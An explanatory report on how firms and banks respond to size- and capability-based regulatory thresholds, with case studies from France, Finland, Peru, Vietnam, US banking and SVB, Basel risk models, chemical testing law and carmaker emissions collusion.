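Ewens and colleagues used the cost of this excess debt to estimate the cost of complying with the rules. As in the notch model, avoiding the rules costs a borderline company as much as complying, so the cost of its excess debt equals its cost of compliance. They then used survey and audit data to extend the result to companies of other sizes. For the median listed company, complying with the disclosure and control rules together cost 4.1% of its market value, counting all future years. This figure doesn't measure how much companies shrink.

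Estimates of regulatory cost based on this clustering differ widely. Dharmapala put the net cost of the audit rule at $4 million to $6 million for a company near the $75 million threshold, counting the few years for which it might expect to stay below. Ewens and colleagues put it at $122,000 a year, which would come to $1.2 million over a decade, in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an earlier draft. They said their estimates were 10% to 70% below those from earlier research and surveys, partly because companies that want lighter rules have an incentive to exaggerate.

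Researchers disagree about whether companies also changed their business. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), whose work Dharmapala summarizes, compared 806 companies that reported being below the $75 million threshold with 485 above it from 2003 to 2005. Those below invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and cut the number of shares that outsiders held. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter of the financial year, when float is measured. Dharmapala also found that companies that repeatedly reported a float just below the threshold had more debt and invested less. Struggling companies may show some of these patterns whatever the rules are, since a company with few good projects invests little and stays small.

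Companies cannot fully control their float. Dharmapala found a larger cluster of companies at $69 million to $71 million than just below $75 million, probably because companies left a margin in case a rise in their share price pushed up their float on the day it was measured.

The effect on companies that had not yet listed was modest. Ewens and colleagues calculated that, in the years after 2000, removing all the costs they measured would have raised a venture-backed company's yearly chance of going public from 0.95% to 1.4%. That accounts for 7.4% of the fall in the rate from its level before 2000.

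### Finnish businesses that sell less

The clearest evidence that firms really hold back comes from very small businesses. Until 2015, Finnish firms with annual sales below €8,500 did not have to charge value-added tax (VAT) or file VAT reports. In *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms*, Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen (2016) used tax records for all Finnish firms from 2000 to 2013 and found a large cluster of firms just below the limit.

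Two reforms help show whether firms were avoiding the tax or the paperwork. Before 2004, a firm that crossed the limit owed VAT on all its sales, including the first €8,500. A firm with sales of €10,000 and no deductible expenses paid €2,200. The 2004 reform phased in the tax as sales rose above the limit, so the same firm paid only €250. If firms were avoiding the tax, the cluster just below the limit should have shrunk, but it did not change. In 2010, the government let firms with sales below €25,000 file one VAT report a year instead of one a month, and claim the tax relief by ticking a box instead of filling in a separate form. The cluster then shrank sharply.

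Harju and colleagues estimate that VAT paperwork cost a small firm about €1,600 a year, almost a fifth of sales at the VAT limit. They found no systematic splitting of firms and no clear support for under-reported sales. This does not rule out some unrecorded cash sales, but it is plausible that firms really did limit their sales, because 90% of those near the limit had a single owner, who could take on less work. Many firms stayed below the limit for years. From 2005 to 2013, sales at Finnish firms just below it did not grow on average, while sales at similar firms in Sweden, which had no VAT limit, grew by 10% to 15% a year. The two countries differ in other ways, but the effect on growth was smaller after the 2010 reform, which also suggests that the paperwork was holding firms back.

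### Splitting the firm or changing who counts

A firm can also keep growing but split its business so that each part stays below the threshold. Onji (2009), cited by Harju and colleagues, found that large Japanese firms did this when Japan introduced a VAT threshold of about $3.3 million in sales. Garicano and colleagues looked for the same response in France. The drop in the number of firms at 50 employees appeared even among firms that belonged to no larger group, so splitting could not be the only cause. But the drop was smaller when they counted the employees of all the companies in each group together, which suggests that some owners had divided their business.

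Peruvian firms can add workers without crossing a regulatory threshold by using people who do not count toward it. Firms with more than 20 employees must share 5% to 10% of their pre-tax profit with staff, depending on the industry. The count includes only people with a formal employment contract, not consultants, trainees or family members. *Size Dependent Policies, Informality and Misallocation* (Dabla-Norris, Jaramillo Mayor and colleagues, 2018) found more firms than expected just below the threshold and fewer above it, both in a survey of 19,204 firms and in tax records for 313,810. The pattern was sharper in the survey, which separated formal employees from other workers.

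Their model suggests that Peru loses up to 1% of GDP if wages cannot fall freely, and that letting firms use uncounted workers barely changes the loss. Some firms use these workers to expand, while others use them to replace formal employees, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Firms with 20 to 35 workers suffer most.

*The Cost of Non-Compliance* (Naugler, 2026) found substitution but no bunching among manufacturers in Vietnam. Vietnamese law requires firms with ten or more formally contracted, paid employees to write internal work rules covering occupational safety, working hours and discipline, and to register them with the government. This requirement already existed in 2013, when the government raised the fine for ignoring it from about $47 to between $240 and $475. Naugler followed about 2,500 manufacturers surveyed every two years from 2005 to 2015, and compared how firms on either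 side of the threshold changed after the increase.

Firms showed no sign of bunching at nine employees after the fine rose. However, firms just below the ten-employee threshold relied more on unpaid workers, who do not count towards it. Firms just above it relied less on unpaid workers and became more profitable and more productive. They were also more likely to register as businesses while still employing some people without written contracts. A researcher who looked only for bunching would have missed these changes in whom firms employed and on what terms.

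The lack of bunching is not surprising, because a firm that broke the rule risked a fine of at most $475, and only if an inspector caught it. That is little reason to turn away a useful tenth employee. The result is weaker evidence of how firms respond to thresholds with expensive duties. But the increase in unpaid work matters for safety, because a workshop with nine formal employees and four unpaid workers has thirteen people at risk and no duty to register safety rules.

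### Emissions, livestock and heavier cars

California's cap-and-trade program makes large emitters buy permits for their greenhouse gases, but exempts facilities that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year. In *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, Oumarou (2024) compared facilities' reported emissions in 2011, before the program began, with those in 2013, and found that a cluster had appeared just below the threshold. The share of facilities below the threshold also rose by more than ten percentage points between 2011 and 2012.

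When Oumarou kept only the facilities that had also reported in 2011, the cluster disappeared and the two years looked almost identical. Statistical tests on these older facilities showed a break at the threshold in only two later years, 2017 and 2021. Oumarou's explanation is that existing plants cannot cheaply change their technology, while new ones can choose equipment that keeps them below the threshold. This is plausible, but a facility that is new to the data may be an old plant that had not reported before, in which case its place below the threshold is not evidence of avoidance.

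Facilities below the threshold made up about 40% of the total on average but produced only 1.12% of emissions, so the exemption leaves little pollution outside the program. Oumarou's model suggests that ending the exemption would raise productivity by 0.2% and output by 0.05% while meeting the same environmental goals. A plant that actually emits less to stay exempt also makes the air cleaner, as in Kaplow's model.

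*Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) reported evidence that some American livestock farms stay below the herd size at which stricter federal water-pollution rules apply. This reduces manure if those farmers keep fewer animals and nobody else keeps more. But if the animals move to a second farm that is also below the threshold, there is just as much manure and none of it comes under the stricter rules.

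Japanese carmakers made cars heavier to qualify for easier fuel-economy targets. The standards used weight only to set each car's target, which fell in steps as weight rose. Suppose a car just under a step must travel 16 kilometers on a liter of fuel, while a car just over it needs only 13. A manufacturer whose car manages 14 can comply by redesigning the engine or by making the car slightly heavier. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) found clusters of models just above the steps, where the easier targets began, and concluded that the policy had made cars heavier. Extra weight burns more fuel and makes a car more dangerous to the people it hits.

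### How the responses compare in size

These studies measure responses in different units, so they do not give a strict ranking, but the differences are still large.

| Threshold | Main response | Size of the response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 employees, France | Declaring fewer staff | Share of firms under-reporting rises from about 50% to 70%; little sign of slower growth | Askenazy and colleagues |
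| $75 million float, US | Issuing less equity and borrowing more | Float about $1.7 million lower on average, or 2% of the threshold | Dharmapala |
| €8,500 in sales, Finland | Selling less | No average growth just below the limit, against 10% to 15% a year in Sweden | Harju and colleagues |
| 20 formal employees, Peru | Fewer formal staff, more uncounted workers | Up to 1% of GDP lost, in a model | Dabla-Norris and colleagues |
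| 10 formal employees, Vietnam | More unpaid workers just below the threshold | No bunching | Naugler |
| 25,000 tonnes, California | Facilities new to the data emit just under the threshold | Mostly absent among older facilities | Oumarou |

Part of the difference is the size of the burden relative to the firm. Finnish owners gave up growth to avoid a paperwork burden equivalent to almost a fifth of their sales. But Garicano and colleagues' estimates imply that a French firm hiring its fiftieth employee takes on costs of about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, or only 0.4% of its wage bill. Few firms would turn down good business to save that much, especially if they could report 49 employees instead.

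It also matters whether anyone checks the size a firm reports. Harju and colleagues cite research finding that large firms in Spain clustered below the size at which tax enforcement became stricter, and did so by evading tax. In Armenia, by contrast, researchers found that firms did not respond to a VAT threshold of €150,000, although they did respond to other regulatory thresholds.

Most of the measured effects are close to the threshold, as the theory predicts. This is partly a result of the method, because researchers usually estimate the normal number of firms near the threshold from firms further away, which assumes that the rule does not affect those firms. Garicano and colleagues instead count the lower number of large firms as an effect of the rule, which is the main reason their estimate of the cost is so high.

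Researchers in poorer countries have often found little or no bunching. Garicano and colleagues suggest that this may be because of many overlapping thresholds, uneven enforcement or poor data. Dabla-Norris and colleagues add that enforcement often depends on governments that can inspect only the largest firms. In Peru, firms with more than 20 employees must share profits with their workers, so the workers themselves have a reason to enforce the rule.

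## What happened when bank rules depended on size and sophistication?

French firms could declare 49 employees because almost nobody checked. American banks file balance sheets with their supervisors every quarter, so a bank near a size threshold cannot easily pretend to be smaller and must either stay below it or comply with the rules above it. Bank regulators have also scaled duties in the opposite direction by letting banks with sophisticated risk models calculate part of their own requirements, which gave those banks a reason to look better than they were.

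### How capital requirements work

A bank lends out money that mostly belongs to its depositors and other lenders. Its capital is the part that belongs to shareholders, which absorbs losses first. A bank with $1,000 million of assets and $60 million of capital can lose $60 million and still repay everyone it owes. Banks usually want to hold less capital than regulators would like because they regard shareholders' money as more expensive than borrowed money.

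The international standards come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors whose members put the standards into national law. The first version, Basel I, dates from 1988. As Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013) describe in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, it sorted assets into a few classes and gave each a risk weight, such as 0% for cash, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for personal loans. A bank's capital had to equal at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets.

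Suppose a bank holds $100 million in cash, $400 million in mortgages and $500 million in personal loans. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 200 + 500 = $700 million, so it needs $56 million of capital. If it moved the mortgage money into personal loans, it would need $72 million. Every bank used the same weights, however large or skilled it was.

### Lighter rules for small banks

According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, the committee's general principles apply to all banks, but it wrote its detailed standards for banks that operate internationally and offers simpler methods for others. The committee's stated aim in *Proportionality* (2024) is to fit rules to a bank's risks and systemic importance (the damage its failure would do to the rest of the financial system) without diluting the standards. Countries largely decide how to do this themselves,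 because the committee's practical advice is voluntary.

Small banks tend to have simpler businesses that are easier to supervise, and their failures do less damage. But the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, points out that they may be more likely to fail, partly because their risks are more concentrated. The usual measure of size is total assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* credits this simple measure with making the rules transparent and hard to game, but warns that a single cutoff can create a "cliff".

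The EU, the UK and Switzerland each have separate rules for small banks. Under EU rules adopted in 2019, a "small and non-complex" bank has assets of no more than €5 billion, little trading activity and no internal risk models, and it has less to report and disclose. The UK began a similar regime in 2024 for mainly domestic banks with up to £20 billion in assets, with simpler capital rules due in January 2027. Since 2020, small Swiss banks have been able to stop calculating risk weights if they hold capital of at least 8% of their total assets and meet stricter liquidity conditions. In exchange for the simpler rules, the bank in the example would need about $80 million of capital instead of $56 million.

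### American banks that stopped below $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis, imposed several rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets. These banks gained a second regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose examiners' manual ran to 924 pages. They could charge a shop no more than 21 cents plus 0.05% for a debit card payment, or 23 cents on a $40 purchase, about half the previous average. After four quarters above the threshold, they also had to run annual stress tests, which forecast their losses in a bad recession.

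In *Fear of $10 Billion* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016), Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang of the New York Fed compared banks' quarterly assets in roughly the five years before and after the Dodd-Frank Act. Among observations between $9 billion and $11 billion, the share below $10 billion rose from 48% to 77%. Banks just under the threshold spent the next year above it in 25 of 167 cases before the act and 16 of 217 cases after it. They found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion, where no new duty began.

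Smaller banks had behaved similarly in the 1990s. The Community Reinvestment Act requires regulators to assess how well banks serve their local areas, including poorer neighborhoods. A reform in that decade spared banks with less than $250 million in assets the more rigorous version of this assessment. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022), banks clustered below $250 million from 1996 to 2004, but not from 1986 to 1993. They did not cluster at $150 million or $350 million.

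The cost banks were avoiding seems to have been modest. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) infers it from the size of the clusters, much as Ewens and colleagues did for listed companies. It estimates that the duties at $10 billion were equivalent to a 0.41% tax on profits, and those at $50 billion to another 0.11%. Together they would cost a bank with $50 billion in assets about $4.2 million a year, or the salaries of 52 compliance officers. These are averages, and a bank that earns a lot from debit cards would lose more. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher, but banks were also lobbying for lighter rules. A small cost can still produce a large cluster, as in the notch model.

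Alvero and colleagues also simulated the effect on competition. Banks above $50 billion gained market share in the simulation, even though they faced the strictest rules, because medium-sized banks limited their growth to stay below the thresholds and fewer small banks entered.

Researchers disagree about what banks near the threshold gave up. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below a threshold increased their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher rates on commercial loans, which would mean that borrowers bore some of the cost. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, also found slower growth, but attributed it to smaller purchases of securities. They found no change in small-business lending or loan rates, though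 they used different data from Bouwman and colleagues, who studied syndicated loans, which several banks make together to large borrowers.

Ballew and colleagues found that of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks approaching the $10 billion threshold slowed their growth by taking in deposits more slowly, then crossed it quickly by buying other banks. After the act, banks near the threshold made more acquisitions and paid higher premiums for them. Nicoletti told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, that the new duties have a fixed cost, so a bank that has to pay it would rather spread it over a much larger business.

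These acquisitions may have made the banks more dangerous, since Ballew and colleagues found that the targets were larger and riskier than before. A rule meant to make banks safer seems to have encouraged some of them to buy riskier ones. The threshold was not the only reason for mergers, however, as American banks had been merging for decades. In *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, Marsh and Jacobs (2026) counted 61 banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in 2010 and had crossed that threshold by the end of 2024. Among the 57 that stayed below $50 billion, the median bank grew by 9.9% a year, but by only 4.6% without mergers. These figures do not isolate the effect of the rules. Marsh and Jacobs also found that 95% of American banks have assets of $6 billion or less, so the threshold concerns few banks.

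Discouraging banks from growing may be useful if large banks endanger everyone else. Morgan and Yang quote Jeremy Stein, a former Fed governor, who compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax on bank size. Kaplow similarly argues that shrinking to escape a rule can reduce harm. This reasoning applies poorly to a $10 billion threshold, because nobody considers a bank of that size a threat to the financial system, and better to thresholds in the hundreds of billions.

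### Moving the threshold, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank's strictest general standards originally applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, Congress raised this threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply the standards from $100 billion. Regulators then replaced the single class of large banks with four, partly through *Changes to Applicability Thresholds for Regulatory Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (Federal Register, 2019). For most banks, additional requirements now begin at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion, and a fourth class covers the few American banks that matter to the global financial system.

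When the thresholds changed, the clusters of banks below them moved too. Siedlarek and Wang (2026) compared bank sizes before and after the change in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, using data from 2016 to 2023. The cluster below $50 billion shrank, and banks became about twice as likely to cross that line. A new cluster appeared below $100 billion and a smaller one below $250 billion. Five banks crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before, but these numbers are too small to show whether the rules slowed banks' growth.

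Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, was one of the banks that kept growing. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, passed $100 billion in assets in June 2021 and had about $212 billion when the bank failed in March 2023. Most of SVB's deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, and the bank had invested its deposits largely in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. After it announced a loss on bond sales, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and managers expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the next day.

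In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers and board first, then its own supervisors, who did not grasp the bank's problems and were slow to force it to fix the ones they found. The review also blamed lighter rules. In July 2018, the Fed raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision of large banks from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Scheduled hours of supervision fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly. The supervisory team did not grow from about 8 people to 20 until 2021.

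SVB did not face the stricter rules as soon as it crossed $100 billion. A long transition period gives a growing bank time to prepare and makes the jump in requirements less abrupt, but it meant that SVB's first supervisory stress test would not have come until 2024. The new supervisory team also inherited satisfactory ratings, including a "strong" rating for liquidity that supervisors had given using standards for smaller banks, and staff hesitated to downgrade the bank so soon afterwards. One of SVB's directors told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. Supervision also lagged SVB's growth because the threshold for stricter oversight had moved.

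The Federal Reserve also estimated that SVB would have been about 9% short of the old liquidity rule's requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. That rule makes a bank hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Fed estimated that the earlier rules would also have made SVB count the losses on some of its bonds, which would have lowered its reported capital by $1.9 billion. But those rules applied in full to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure, and the Fed noted in a footnote that SVB might have limited its size or foreign business to avoid them.

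Critics accept most of this account but dispute its emphasis on the lighter rules. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, published by the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, agrees that the managers and supervisors failed, but names inflation and the Fed's interest rate rises as the third cause. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, notes that Fed staff were reviewing their own work under great time pressure. The firm puts more trust in a later report by the Fed's inspector general.

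The critics have a strong case that the lighter rules were not the main cause of SVB's failure. SVB had breached its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017, before the 2018 law, and no ordinary liquidity rule prepares a bank to lose about 85% of its deposits in two days. According to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the Fed accepted in its review that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank, though they would probably have made it more resilient. The lighter rules probably mattered most because they delayed supervisors. With earlier stress tests and a larger team, supervisors could have forced the bank to change its investments before interest rates rose, though we can't tell from a single failure whether they would have.

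SVB hired consultants to prepare for the stricter rules and grew past the threshold, so it is not an example of a bank staying small to avoid duties. The high threshold still had a drawback, because the bank's risks grew faster than its ability to control them, and the duties that might have exposed this gap did not yet apply.

### Banks that calculated their own risks

In April 2022, SVB's managers dealt with a breach of the bank's own limit on interest rate risk by changing a model's assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. The change did not reduce the risk, and because the limit was internal, it did not affect the bank's legal requirements. But under Basel II, the second version of the international banking standards, a bank's models could directly lower the capital the law required.

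The Basel Committee published Basel II in 2004. A bank could use a standardized method, in which risk weights depended mostly on credit ratings from outside agencies, or ask its supervisor to approve its internal models. These models estimate how likely each borrower is to default and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would then lose. The bank feeds these estimates into a formula set by the committee. Regulators hoped to match capital more closely to risk and to encourage banks to measure it better, so the rule rewarded safety maturity.

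Under the formula, a small change in a bank's estimate of default risk can noticeably change how much capital it must hold. For an unsecured corporate loan with two and a half years to run, a 2% yearly chance of default gives a risk weight of about 115%, so the bank must hold $9.2 million of capital against a $100 million loan. If the bank estimates the chance at 1%, the risk weight falls to about 92% and the required capital to $7.4 million. The borrower is the same in both cases, and it may take years of defaults to show that the lower estimate was wrong.

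*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used records of individual loans to study the change in Germany. Banks moved their portfolios to internal models in stages over several years, so the study could compare loans made by the same bank at the same time, some under its models and others under the standardized method. A 2015 version of the paper found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models had predicted. Loans made under the models also defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the standardized method, even though their risk weights were lower.

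The study period included the financial crisis, and a severe recession could make any model look too optimistic, but that would not explain why loans with lower risk weights did worse. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about extra risk that the official estimates left out. Underreporting was greater at banks that had more to gain from it.

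Models are expensive to build and defend, so mainly large banks used them, and these banks could then lend more with the same capital. Behn and colleagues found that the large banks expanded at the expense of smaller competitors. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they argued that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability.

Mariathasan and Merrouche studied the annual accounts of 115 banks in 21 mostly rich countries from 2004 to 2010. All the banks eventually received approval to use internal models. Once a bank had approval, its risk-weighted assets fell by 2.9 cents for each dollar of total assets. For the average bank, this raised the reported capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points without any new money from shareholders. That is a large effect, given that much of the debate over the next standards, Basel III, was about raising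 the requirement by around two points.

Better measurement could also lower risk weights if the old method had overstated the risk of some loans, but Mariathasan and Merrouche argue that this explains only part of the fall. The drop was larger at banks with little capital, in countries where the law gave supervisors weaker powers, and where each supervisor had many banks with models to oversee. Weak banks did not have worse models in general, so their low figures were probably not accidental. They also raised their dividends by more after approval. Among banks that later failed, those on the standardized method reported rising risk before they collapsed, while those with models did not, and the weak banks with models reported falling risk.

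Both studies compare different loans or different banks, so the underlying risk may have differed. Matthew Plosser and João Santos avoided this problem in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018) by using syndicated loans in the United States, where several banks lend to the same company on the same terms and should reach similar estimates of its chance of default. They found that banks with less capital gave systematically lower estimates than the other lenders to the same borrower. Honest disagreement would produce differences between banks, but there is no obvious reason it would make the banks that most needed a lower figure the most optimistic.

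These studies measured understated risk rather than exaggerated skill, but the two are closely related because a bank gets the lower requirement only if its supervisor believes its model is good. A bank just under $10 billion in assets gained by staying in the less capable class, while a bank with a model gained by appearing to know that its loans were safe. Supervisors could read a bank's size off its balance sheet, but researchers needed years of loan records to detect bias in a bank's risk estimates. Organizations therefore have a reason to hide what they can do when a rule rewards low capability, and to overstate it when a rule rewards high capability.

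### The output floor

In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much a bank could lower its capital requirements by using its own models. Under this limit, called the output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot be lower than 72.5% of the figure from the standardized method.

Suppose a bank has $800 million of risk-weighted assets under the standardized method, which would require $64 million of capital. The floor is 72.5% of $800 million, or $580 million, so the bank needs at least $46.4 million of capital even if its own models produce a lower figure.

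| Risk-weighted assets from the bank's models | Capital needed without a floor | Capital needed with the 72.5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| $650 million | $52 million | $52 million |
| $500 million | $40 million | $46.4 million |
| $400 million | $32 million | $46.4 million |

A bank whose models already put its risk-weighted assets below the $580 million floor gains nothing from another optimistic assumption. A bank at $650 million can still cut its required capital by up to $5.6 million by understating its risks. The floor also reduces the reward for measuring risk well. A bank whose loans really are safe enough to justify $400 million must hold as much capital as a bank that understated its figure and should have reported $580 million. The safer bank could therefore replace some of its safe loans with riskier ones without needing more capital.

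Countries have adopted the floor at different speeds. The EU began at 50% in January 2025 and is phasing in the rest by 2030. At the 2026 level of 55%, the bank whose models give $400 million needs $35.2 million of capital, so it still keeps most of its saving. The UK postponed its version until January 2027, with full effect also in 2030. US regulators proposed a 72.5% floor in 2023 but did not adopt it. In March 2026 they published a new proposal for the wider capital rules, which Siedlarek and Wang mention. American banks already had less to gain from their models because, since Dodd-Frank, the largest banks that use them have also had to meet the standardized requirement, which works like a 100% floor.

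## What happens when duties depend on what a firm knows or has shown it can do?

Banks that used internal models gained by reporting low risk, but they had to measure the risk of their loans before they could report it. Under other rules, a firm can escape a duty by never investigating a danger, or by never showing that it could prevent one. American chemical law, for example, relied for decades on whatever companies already knew. Authorities in the United States and Europe have accused carmakers of agreeing not to compete over cleaner exhaust. Negligence law creates a similar problem, because courts expect more of those who know more.

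### New chemicals without safety tests

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over most industrial chemicals. A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical. The notice had to include any test results the company already had, but the company did not have to run tests. Unless the EPA acted during the review period, the company could start production.

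As in the earlier testing example, a company that ran no tests had no bad results to hand over. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, reported that most notices contained no test data and only about 15% contained health or safety data. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, similarly put the share of notices without any test data at 67% and the share without health data at 85%.

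The EPA could order a company to test a chemical only by issuing a formal rule. It first had to find that existing data were inadequate. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies would make a lot of it and that people or the environment might be substantially exposed. The agency therefore needed some evidence about a chemical before it could demand more. By 2005 it had used this power for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when its reviews began in 1979.

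The EPA mostly predicted the toxicity of new chemicals from tests on substances with similar molecular structures. In a 2001 study by PPG Industries, a chemical company, the predictions were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for effects on algae growth. EPA officials believed that the models produced more false alarms than missed dangers. GAO considered the models especially weak on general health effects.

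GAO attributes the low share of notices with test data to the burden of testing, since some tests took more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company that expected to sell small amounts of a chemical might have skipped such a test even if a bad result had no legal consequences, so the low share does not prove that companies feared what they might find. Whatever the reason, companies rarely tested voluntarily but did test when the law required it. In 1993 the EPA and the EU could compare the EPA's predictions with real test results because companies had filed those results with their notifications in Europe.

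Congress rewrote TSCA in 2016. A company can no longer start making a new chemical just because the review period has run out, since the EPA must first reach a decision about its risk. If the agency has too little information to judge, it must issue an order that protects against the possible risk, for example by limiting production until the company supplies test results. This comes closer to a duty by default, because missing data can now delay or restrict a product. But the reform set no minimum set of tests, so a company can still file a notice without test results and leave the EPA to rely on the agency's own models.

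How strongly the new rule rewards testing depends partly on how the EPA treats a well-documented notice. In 2023, GAO reported that the agency had typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days between 2017 and 2022. A company gains little by testing if it waits about as long with full test results as it would with none.

The delays have also given Congress a reason to reconsider the law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026), House Republicans proposed in January 2026 to speed up approvals and narrow the health and environmental concerns that the EPA may raise. A Senate committee released a separate draft in February. In *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress was unlikely to make substantive changes before the end of the year.

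### No data, no market

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 and follows the principle of "no data, no market". A company must register any substance it makes or imports at one tonne or more a year and supply data on its hazards, running tests if none exist. More data are required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. In a 2007 comparison of REACH with the US law TSCA, GAO noted that REACH also makes companies responsible for showing that their chemicals are safe, whereas TSCA made the EPA prove that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it.

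Under REACH, a company cannot skip a listed test because it expects a bad result. But the law ties the tests to volume, which is a rough guide to danger. A few hundred kilograms of a potent poison may do more harm than thousands of tonnes of a mild irritant. American officials had the same problem with a voluntary program for chemicals made in large amounts, and told GAO that some chemicals made in smaller amounts might also need testing.

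The tonnage bands are also notches. Suppose the extra tests required at 10 tonnes a year have a one-time cost of €200,000, and the company earns €30,000 on each tonne it sells. A company with customers for 12 tonnes a year gives up €60,000 a year by staying just under 10, so it would recover the cost of the tests in a little over three years. A company with customers for 10.5 tonnes gives up only €15,000 a year and would need more than thirteen years. It will probably stay below 10 tonnes, especially if it expects a competitor to replace the chemical before then.

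REACH counts the tonnage of each manufacturer or importer separately. If five importers each bring in 900 kilograms of the same substance, 4.5 tonnes enter the EU and none of them has to register it. They may not be trying to avoid the rule, since many customers need only small amounts. But an importer could deliberately avoid registration by dividing its orders among several subsidiaries.

The incentive to avoid knowledge returns for dangers outside the required tests. A company needs special authorization to use a chemical that regulators have listed as of very high concern, for instance because it probably causes serious harm to health. A company that ran an additional study and found such an effect could be supplying the evidence for the listing. Mandatory testing solves the problem only for the dangers that lawmakers thought to include in the required tests, as with the American rules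 on bicycle brakes.

### Carmakers that did not compete to be clean

In the chemicals cases, the company avoided learning about a hazard, but a carmaker can have a reason to avoid showing that it can remove one. If a regulator requires whatever the industry has shown to be feasible, a carmaker that perfects a cleaner exhaust system gives the regulator grounds to demand it from every carmaker. This is a version of the ratchet effect in which one firm's performance sets the target for a whole industry. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) uses game theory to analyze the relationship between carmakers and this kind of regulator.

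A made-up example shows why the carmakers might want to act together. Suppose one of four carmakers can develop an exhaust device for 20, and buyers will not pay extra for it. Once the device works, the regulator makes every carmaker install it, at a cost of 100 each. The inventor would lose 120, so it would rather not develop the device. But if it can patent the device and charge each of its three rivals 50, it collects 150 and comes out 30 ahead, while each rival loses 150. Any of the four might therefore develop the device at the others' expense. If they all agree in advance to share such patents without charge, the inventor would again lose 120, so nobody develops the device.

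In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for allegedly conspiring not to compete in researching, making or installing anti-pollution devices, or in buying patents from outsiders. According to *Autos*, a Time magazine report from that month, the suit accused them of "hindering and delaying" the development of these devices as far back as 1953. Part of the case concerned a 1955 agreement to license their patents to one another.

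The companies settled that October through a consent decree. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. A regulator that hears only an agreed industry position learns what the least willing company will admit. If companies file separate statements, one may say that a stricter standard is possible.

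The government never proved its case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, and the carmakers refused to settle if they had to admit liability. Cities and states objected to settling without an admission, because one would have helped them claim damages. In a later suit, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. The companies also had an innocent reason to cooperate, since Time reported that the federal government had encouraged them to develop the devices together.

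The restrictions also loosened over time. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) let the companies file joint statements without separate ones, although they still could not agree to withhold individual statements. It also limited the decree to five more years.

European regulators had stronger evidence against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche. Modern diesel cars inject a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust, where it turns harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. More AdBlue generally cleans the exhaust better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. According to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021), the companies held frequent technical meetings between June 2009 and October 2014 and colluded not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond what the law required.

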